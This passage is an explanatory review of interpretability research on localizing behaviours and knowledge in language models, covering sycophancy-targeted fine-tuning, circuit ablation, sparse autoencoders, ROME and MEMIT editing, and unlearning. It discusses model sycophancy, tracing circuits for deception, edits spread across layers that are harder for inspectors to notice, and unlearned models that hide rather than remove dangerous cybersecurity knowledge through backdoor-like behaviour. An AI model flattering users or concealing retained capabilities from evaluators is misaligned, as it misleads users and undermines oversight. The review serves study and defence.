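In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) use a probe to decide which parts of a model to train to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning changes too much of the model, which can cause new problems. They say that updating only the neurons most responsible for sycophancy is more precise and needs less data.

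They trained a probe on SAE latents from several layers to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. They converted the probe's weights back into the model's own coordinates and kept the largest weights, up to 20% of the total, which selected about 3% of the units. While fine-tuning on non-sycophantic answers, they set the gradient (the signal that determines how each weight changes) to zero for all other units.

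O'Brien and colleagues call these units neurons, but their description implies that they are coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. The selection leaves out 80% of the probe's total weight, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the selected 3% could detect sycophancy on their own.

They report that the method matches or exceeds the best existing ones on four benchmarks. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were mixed. Lower numbers mean less sycophancy, and the last column shows a version that selected the units with a dense probe instead:

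| Test | Before training | Units selected with SAE latents | Units selected with a dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic choices, questions about language technology | 91.3% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Sycophantic choices, philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 54.0% |
| Sycophantic choices, politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Mirroring the user's position | 4.39 | 2.68 | 2.35 |
| Accepting delusional statements | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.35 |

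The first two rows show large improvements, although picking randomly between the two answers would also give 50%. On politics the model became much more sycophantic. Both ways of selecting units gave similar results, so the training data may have mattered more than the choice of units. O'Brien and colleagues compared their method with the untrained model, two existing methods and the dense-probe version, but not with training a random 3% of the units on the same data. The experiment can therefore show that training a small part of a model changes its sycophancy, but not that the selected part was responsible.

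## Switching off parts of a model to find where it is sparse

A probe can show that a few neurons predict a behaviour, but not that the model depends on them. To test that, researchers use ablation, which means switching off parts of the model and seeing how its output changes. The simplest version sets a neuron's activation to zero. But some neurons' activations are rarely near zero, so zeroing them may make later layers fail only because they receive unusual values. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a set of texts, which removes the information about the current input but keeps the value typical.

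### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a small set of units, and the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues score circuits with two numbers. Let $m$ measure the behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores "are" than "is" after "The parents". Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, $\bar C$ the model with only the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit ablated. Then

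$$
\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad
\text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}
$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above the alternative, and the fully ablated model scores them equally. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model still produces a gap of 2 points without the circuit, completeness is 0.5, because other units can produce half of the original gap. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If either of two groups of 50 neurons could produce the full gap alone, each group would be perfectly faithful, but switching it off would change nothing.

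There are too many sets of units to try them all, so circuit tracing estimates each unit's importance from gradients. It multiplies the change in a unit's activation between "The parent" and "The parents" by the effect that a small change in that activation has on $m$. The researcher keeps the units with the highest estimates and ablates the rest to check. The circuit's size is only an upper limit on how small a circuit can be found, because a better search might find a smaller one.

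It also depends on the basis, and researchers disagree about whether learned features or neurons are the better choice.

### The case for learned features

If neurons are in superposition, many of them are polysemantic, serving several unrelated concepts. A circuit made of neurons would then include many that are only partly relevant. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons this way in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and say that a neuron contributes to different features in different contexts. Learned features are meant to separate these roles, and some of the earlier evidence supports this. Cunningham and colleagues had to edit fewer SAE latents than principal components to change a prediction, and transcoder latents picked out two-word phrases that single neurons did not.

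However, even perfect features might not have sparse connections, because their directions overlap in the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson explain that two features can therefore appear strongly connected even if they never interact on real text. These connections, called "interference weights", are useless or harmful to the model, but a researcher who reads the connections directly can't easily tell them from useful ones.

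### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE doesn't fully reconstruct the activations, and the difference between an activation and its reconstruction is called the error term. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents, they followed common practice and counted the error term as a single unit that could be part of the circuit, although it is a whole vector. An SAE circuit can therefore be short partly because one unit contains everything the SAE failed to express sparsely.

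Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether larger SAEs would solve this. They tried to predict the error of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models from the original activation, using a linear formula. The formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew, and they think it includes features that the SAE has not yet learned.

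The unpredictable part of the SAEs' error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs got larger, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this part alone, they got poorer reconstructions and less interpretable latents. It still affected the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. The SAEs' simple encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause, because optimizing the code separately for each input reduced the unpredictable error only slightly. Part of the activation may therefore have no sparse description in terms of single directions, however many latents the SAE has.

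The usual measure of reconstruction can also understate the error. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, which can put nearly all the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, where this direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions. The gap is much smaller in some published SAEs, such as Gemma Scope 2, where the error outside the dominant direction is about twice the reported error.

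The same direction also distorts ablation. Suppose it is the first axis and the activation is (12, 0). A single latent along (1, 0), with a value of 12, reconstructs the activation exactly. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), with a value of 10 each, also reconstruct it exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. If we ablate the first of these two, we are left with (6, −8). The model's activation had 0 in the second coordinate, so any damage the −8 does comes from the SAE's choice of latents.

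Delisle and Tan found that this happens in practice. In four models, removing only the part of a latent outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. In the five most affected models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 latents that seemed most important had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. TopK training doesn't favor one large latent over a few that cancel, but an L1 penalty does, since the values add up to 12 for the single latent and 20 for the few. For GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty raised the recurrence rate among the top 50 latents from 6% to 95%. Setting the dominant direction aside before training also made the top latents much more stable, although the dictionary as a whole remained about as unstable.

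SAEs can also miss rare features. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three common SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If the same is true of language models, a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour is among the least likely to get its own latent.

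### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Those studies had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which are no more meaningful than any other coordinates of the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons inside the layer, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller.

One study tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model must choose between "have" and "has". About 100 neurons were enough to control its choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons matched SAE latents in sparsity only with a better method of estimating importance. With an older method, neurons had looked somewhat less sparse than SAE latents in the same model.

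The connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Their neuron count also leaves out attention, which carries information from the subject to the verb.

In a second test, Arora and colleagues traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Over 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron was enough in most cases to make the model answer with the state. This is good evidence that some neurons have understandable roles, but weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the 23 were chosen for being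 easy to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Cammarata's case against superposition begins with InceptionV1, an image model that helped inspire the idea. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After changes to the architecture, but not to the model's size or training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, whereas under superposition we would expect unrelated concepts to share a neuron.

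Cammarata's explanation for language models is that a neuron's role starts with one idea and expands to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses might call it polysemantic. Cammarata says the estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job depends on how many weak activations you count. For example, one neuron activates strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on voyages in general and steam engines.

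### Do weak activations matter?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off weak activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts for each token raised the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The study also found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

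The 92.2% makes the model look sparser than it is. inneratom-ai points out that the test left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss. The larger objection is that bigger models need more neurons per token. This was true in Gemma 3 and in all three other families of ordinary (non-expert) models, where the number rose by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to 6 in Qwen3.

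An average loss can also hide damage to rare behaviour. If pruning tripled the loss on one typical token in a thousand and affected nothing else, the average would rise by 0.2%. This matters for safety because this kind of pruning removes weak signals spread over many neurons, which are what we would expect from a thinly spread change.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability is most useful if it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the post suggests repeating the tests on nonsense text, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post doesn't report results on these texts, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that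 neurons fail on them.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap defend neurons in a different way, by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

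They read these contributions with the J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If a neuron's fixed output vector were a mixture of unrelated concepts, several should show up whenever the neuron fires, so the result is evidence against superposition in the neurons' outputs. But Gurnee and colleagues describe these verbalizable concepts as a small part of a large volume of automatic processing, so the lens could miss a second contribution that the model never puts into words.

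Second, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving outputs to other layers. This answers the objection that each layer might have its own code, and lets researchers compare neurons from different layers in the same terms. The post also covers facts, which usually involve many neurons.

The two sides may partly be describing different parts of the model. Linsefors expects superposition only in the residual stream, arguing that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that compression is more necessary there. If so, neurons would be a good basis for describing what a layer computes, but the signals between layers would still overlap.

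Both sides also need better controls. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), probes, SAEs and even some causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that used standard statistics and found "social" activity in a dead salmon. Readable neurons or latents are therefore more convincing if the same procedure finds far fewer of them in an untrained network.

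### Training a model to be sparse

Another approach is to make the model sparse during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

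They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error on the training data. Switching off only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

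The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A circuit for nested lists passed a harder test, which was to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Long lists did cause this error, and they also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability.

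Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it less capable. Making it larger with the same number of non-zero weights makes it more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

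To get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect on a second behaviour was weaker.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

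The training constraint makes these models sparse, so the results can't show that ordinary models are sparse. If anything, the 16-fold difference suggests that ordinary training spreads the same ability more widely. Some of the difference may come from the basis, though, because the circuits include coordinates of the residual stream, and little in ordinary training pushes those coordinates to align with concepts.

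### From one task to a broad trait

Safety researchers usually want to know about something broad, such as whether a model deceives people. We can learn little about this from a small circuit for a narrow task, partly because of how the test works. Subtracting the score for "is" from the score for "are" cancels everything that raises both, including whatever makes a verb likely. Mean ablation also sets every neuron outside the circuit to its average. If those averages come from similar sentences, they already contain most of what the sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to supply what differs.

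Ordinary text requires far more neurons. inneratom-ai found that OLMo 7B, which is similar in size to Llama 3.1 8B, needs about 105,000 neurons on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. That is about 500 times the number that sufficed for subject-verb agreement, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the two tests rank and ablate neurons differently.

Small circuits can also add up to a large one. Suppose that deception takes 1,000 different forms and each depends on 100 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The trait is sparse if every form uses the same 100 neurons, but if each uses its own random 100, together they involve about 90,000. Researchers who studied only one form would find a circuit of 100 neurons in either case. To distinguish the cases, they would have to trace many forms, see whether the combined list of neurons stops growing, and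 test whether ablating those neurons also prevents forms that weren't used to compile the list.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a translated sparse model on a narrow but important set of texts, with deception as one example. They also warn that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, and that some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

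## Editing a fact or removing knowledge at one place

A single fact seems more likely to depend on a small part of a model than a broad trait such as deception does. If a model stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" in one place, researchers could edit the fact there without changing anything else, and could delete dangerous knowledge the same way. The best-known editing methods started from this assumption. They change facts, but they also work in layers where the fact doesn't appear to be stored, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact is stored where the edit was made.

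### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts with causal tracing, which runs a model on the same sentence three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
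3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

If the third run makes "Seattle" likely again, the restored activation must carry information about the fact. Its indirect effect is

$$
P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})
$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later copies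 the information to the end of the sentence.

In tracing, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, sometimes as many as ten, so a strong effect points to a region of the model rather than a single layer.

### ROME, step by step

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats $W$ as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the output $Wk$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME has to change $W$ so that the same key produces a different value.

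Meng and colleagues first found the key $k_*$ by running the model on 50 short random texts that each ended with "The Space Needle" and averaging the neuron activations.

Gradient descent then finds a vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. This search doesn't change any weights. It also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", because the edit should change the Space Needle's location while the model still describes it as a tower.

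Finally, ROME changes the weights:

$$
\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}
$$

If we multiply both sides by $k_*$, the fraction becomes $v_*-Wk_*$, so the new output is exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, records which neurons are active together in ordinary text. It shifts the change towards neurons that are seldom active in other text. Suppose a layer has two neurons, $k_*$ is (1, 1), and $C$ is diagonal, with 9 for a neuron that is often active and 1 for a neuron that rarely is. ROME then makes 10% of the change through the often active neuron and 90% through the rarely active one. The average squared disturbance to other text is 0.9 times the squared size of the edit, compared with 2.5 times if the change were split equally.

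The edit is local and low-rank but not sparse in the weights. In GPT-2 XL, $W$ has about 10 million entries. The update multiplies a column of 1,600 numbers by a row of 6,400, so an entry stays the same only if one of its two factors is zero. Since $C^{-1}$ mixes the neurons, even the weights of a neuron that is inactive for the subject usually change.

A dense change can still be easy to find if we know its structure. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's update to identify the edited layers. Similarly, the 10,000 small changes in the earlier example become obvious in a basis that includes their common direction.

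Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 question-answering records. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer achieved 99.6%, so the case for ROME depends on how its edits affect other prompts. On a harder set of false statements, they report that ROME's edits carried over to rephrased questions and left other subjects unaffected, while each competing method did worse on at least one of these measures.

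### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts together and spreads each one over a range of layers. For each fact, MEMIT finds the change to the residual stream at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. It then works upwards from the lowest layer, modifying each one to supply a roughly equal part of that change. With six layers, the lowest supplies a sixth of the change, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recalculates what remains each time, because changing one layer alters the input to the later ones.

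*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for one layer as

$$
\Delta=(M-WK)\,K^{\top}\,(C+KK^{\top})^{-1}
$$

Here $K$ has one column for each new key, and $M$ has the values the layer should return for them. $C$ limits how much the edit disturbs existing knowledge, as in ROME, and $KK^{\top}$ accounts for overlap between the new keys.

MEMIT deliberately makes an edit less sparse by spreading it across several layers. If we split a change of size 1 equally between six layers, the absolute changes still add up to 1, but their squares add up to only a sixth. MEMIT's designers wanted small changes because earlier work had linked these to more robust edits. Spreading an edit this way would also make it harder to notice for anyone who inspected one layer at a time.

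A large batch of edits doesn't have to be low-rank either, because each fact can add 1 to the rank of the update. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used MEMIT to make 10,000 edits to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The matrices MEMIT edits in GPT-J have 4,096 rows, so 10,000 facts are enough to give the update full rank. The edit is then local only in that it is confined to six of the model's 28 layers.

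### Does tracing show where to edit?

If ROME works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best where tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. They found that the editing methods targeted layers 4–9, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

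For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and edited the fact at each layer separately. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

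Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so once we know whether an edit was in the last layer, there is little variation left for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and they varied the task to give tracing a better chance:

| Task | What the edit has to do, for a university in Madrid |
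|---|---|
| Inject an error | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Reverse the trace | Make it give the answer that it gave when the name was noisy |
| Erase the fact | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Amplify the fact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Force the fact | Make it answer "Spain" even when the name is noisy |

Across these methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task was to force the fact, which uses the same input as tracing. Even for that task, ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked best. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero.

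Hase and colleagues still see some use in tracing, because it had singled out the last token of the subject's name, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They acknowledge that they tested only short English prompts, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

### Why the wrong layer works

One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without removing it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together raise the score of "Seattle" by 5 points. An edit at layer 6 that raises the score of "Paris" by 8 changes the answer, even though the later layers still raise the score of "Seattle" as before. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, citing evidence that reordering a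 transformer's layers does little harm. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that reordering layers does great harm, which makes their own result harder to explain.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proposes a more specific mechanism that would explain why edits succeed at nearly every layer. A layer may have "dormant" pathways, which are directions that could affect the answer but play little part in normal processing. A rank-one edit can connect the subject's key to one of these pathways, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

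Both explanations undermine a common test of localization claims, which is to change the part in question and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the part can control the behaviour. To support localization, the researcher also has to show that similar changes elsewhere fail, and Hase and colleagues found that such changes mostly succeed.

Some recent work no longer searches for a fact's location. *CounterMoral* (2026), a benchmark for editing a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at a software library's default layer instead of using causal tracing to choose one.

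### What editing misses and what it damages

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it, which researchers call ripple effects. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and should not tell visitors to fly to Seattle. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites 2023 work by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, which found that editing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it.

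Some of these failures are unsurprising given ROME's design. The edit takes effect when the neurons' activations resemble the key for "The Space Needle". The question "Which famous towers are in Seattle?" doesn't contain that name, so the model may process it almost as before. Standard tests can also hide the problem because they reward an editor for leaving other facts unchanged, which is right for unrelated facts but not for facts that should change as a consequence of the edit. A correct edit to one fact may require changes to hundreds of others, although the localized view treats facts as separate entries.

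Edits also interfere with each other. Suppose the key for each new edit has a similarity of 0.1 with the key for an earlier one (where 1 means the same direction). If all keys and edits are equally large, and we ignore the correction by $C$, each new edit shifts the earlier fact's value by a tenth of the original edit's size. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, then after 1,000 edits they add up to about $0.1\times\sqrt{1000}\approx3.2$ times the size of the original edit, enough to swamp it. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that real models get worse as edits accumulate, first gradually and then abruptly.

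One remedy is to restrict the update to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to protect, the editor looks for an update with $\Delta K_0=0$, which leaves their values unchanged. *CaseEdit* (2025) applies this idea, called null-space constrained editing, to commonsense knowledge in small models. The method needs existing knowledge to be approximately low-rank, because if the protected keys spanned the whole space, the only update that satisfied the constraint would be zero. Each further protected fact also leaves fewer directions for new ones.

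These benchmarks now test more than simple facts, but some still use older models. *CounterMoral* ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and tested only one method, ROME, on a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how well editing works in current systems.

### How many neurons a fact needs

Switching neurons off gives a different picture of where facts are stored. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how models store and recall facts in superposition, and their work is part of the reason many researchers came to see facts as spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap revisited this in their defence of neurons as a basis and confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls the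 fact through several paths that a researcher can interpret.

凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the number as 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. The model has about 460,000 neurons, so even 273 is 0.06% of them, which makes the facts sparse by that measure but not confined to one place.

These facts therefore have almost the opposite structure to a ROME edit, which is confined to one layer but changes nearly every weight in the matrix it edits. If there are several paths to the same answer, that would also help explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. Restoring one path may be enough to recover the answer, but removing one may have little effect because the others still work.

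A list of 273 readable neurons is short enough for a person to check. The list is less useful for deleting the fact, because neurons that represent related concepts probably contribute to other facts too. For example, switching off the neuron that promotes "John" would harm answers about both password-cracking software and the Gospels.

### Hiding knowledge instead of removing it

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or instructions for cyberattacks, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Some methods explicitly rely on localization. *SIMU* (2025) describes a family that first identifies the parts of a model that matter for the unwanted knowledge, then updates only those parts. The parts may be layers, neurons or single weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that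 scores neurons by how much they contribute to private information. Other methods train the model to do badly on the unwanted topic and well on everything else.

Researchers usually test unlearning by checking whether the model still answers questions about the topic. Shone and Dunlap looked inside models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still favoured the correct answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The methods whose effects generalized seemed to work through something like a backdoor, a response that only certain inputs trigger.

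A model that scores at chance level on a multiple-choice test may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but be unable to use it in that test. A training objective that depends only on the model's answers doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and blocking an answer may take a much smaller change than removing everything that produces it.

Evidence from outside the model supports this. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but more demanding tests showed that they had not. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives a worst-case recovery rate of 84.3%.

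Hiding knowledge can still be useful. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) held selected SAE latents at fixed values while the model ran. This reduced the model's ability to answer harmful questions but preserved its performance on harmless ones. This result is some of the better evidence that a few learned features can control access to a dangerous topic. But the method doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't show that the knowledge is confined to those features.

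### Unlearning when the location is known

It is hard to tell whether an unlearning method has changed the right weights, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Checking against an attribution method would only show whether the two methods agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, divided them into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model's layers. When the model trained on text about someone, only the weights for that person's group could change.

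The unlearning methods had to remove details about people in three of the groups and keep the rest. The weights for those three groups made up 15% of the total, so picking weights at random would be right 15% of the time. Boglioni and colleagues found that even the best current methods were highly imprecise and that the details could resurface, although the models' answers suggested that unlearning had worked. When they specified which weights a simple method should change, it removed the details more thoroughly than the best existing methods, and the details were harder to bring back.

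This seems to contradict the finding that location hardly matters for editing, probably because the two studies defined success differently. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as erased if the model became less likely to give the answer, which an override in any layer can achieve. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the information could come back, and an override leaves it in the model.

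Boglioni and colleagues chose to confine the planted details to a small share of the weights, so the details don't show that ordinary knowledge is equally confined. Even this share is sparse only in a loose sense, since 5% of the weights in their 7-billion-parameter model is still roughly 300 million numbers. If ordinary training stores a fact in weights that also serve many other purposes, the fact couldn't be removed cleanly even if its location were known exactly.

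Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, measured how much this sharing matters. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia. For a fraction of the training that ranged from none to all of it, biology articles could change only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. The larger this fraction, the more the model's activations for biology differed from those for other topics.

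They then tried to remove biology from all six models with three standard methods, none of which used information about how the models had been trained. When the same amount of biology had been forgotten, the models that kept it most separate had lost about four times less of their other knowledge under two of the methods. Under the third, they had lost about 1.3 times less, which could be noise. The special training may have changed the models in other ways too, so separation might not be the only cause. If it is the main one, developers could make knowledge easier to remove by deciding before training what they may later want to delete.

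## How many weights fine-tuning changes

Wybitul and colleagues chose in advance which weights could store what the model learned about biology. In ordinary fine-tuning every weight can change, so a developer who wants to know what training did to a model might start by counting the weights that changed.

A change to a model's weights can take very little information to describe without being sparse or low-rank, so different measures of its size can give very different results. For example, suppose we add a fixed random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to a weight matrix, and training only chooses the number that multiplies the random matrix. Training adjusts one number, but the change alters all 16.8 million weights and almost certainly has full rank.

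### A few hundred trained numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. They wrote the weights as

$$
\theta=\theta_0+P(z)
$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers that training adjusts, and $P$ is a fixed random transformation that spreads each of them over the whole model. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

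For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, the intrinsic dimension was 207 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 774 for judging whether two questions do. For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 1,608 and 8,030. The intrinsic dimension of such tasks also fell steadily during pre-training, although pre-training never used those tasks. A low intrinsic dimension therefore partly reflects how much the model had already learned before fine-tuning.

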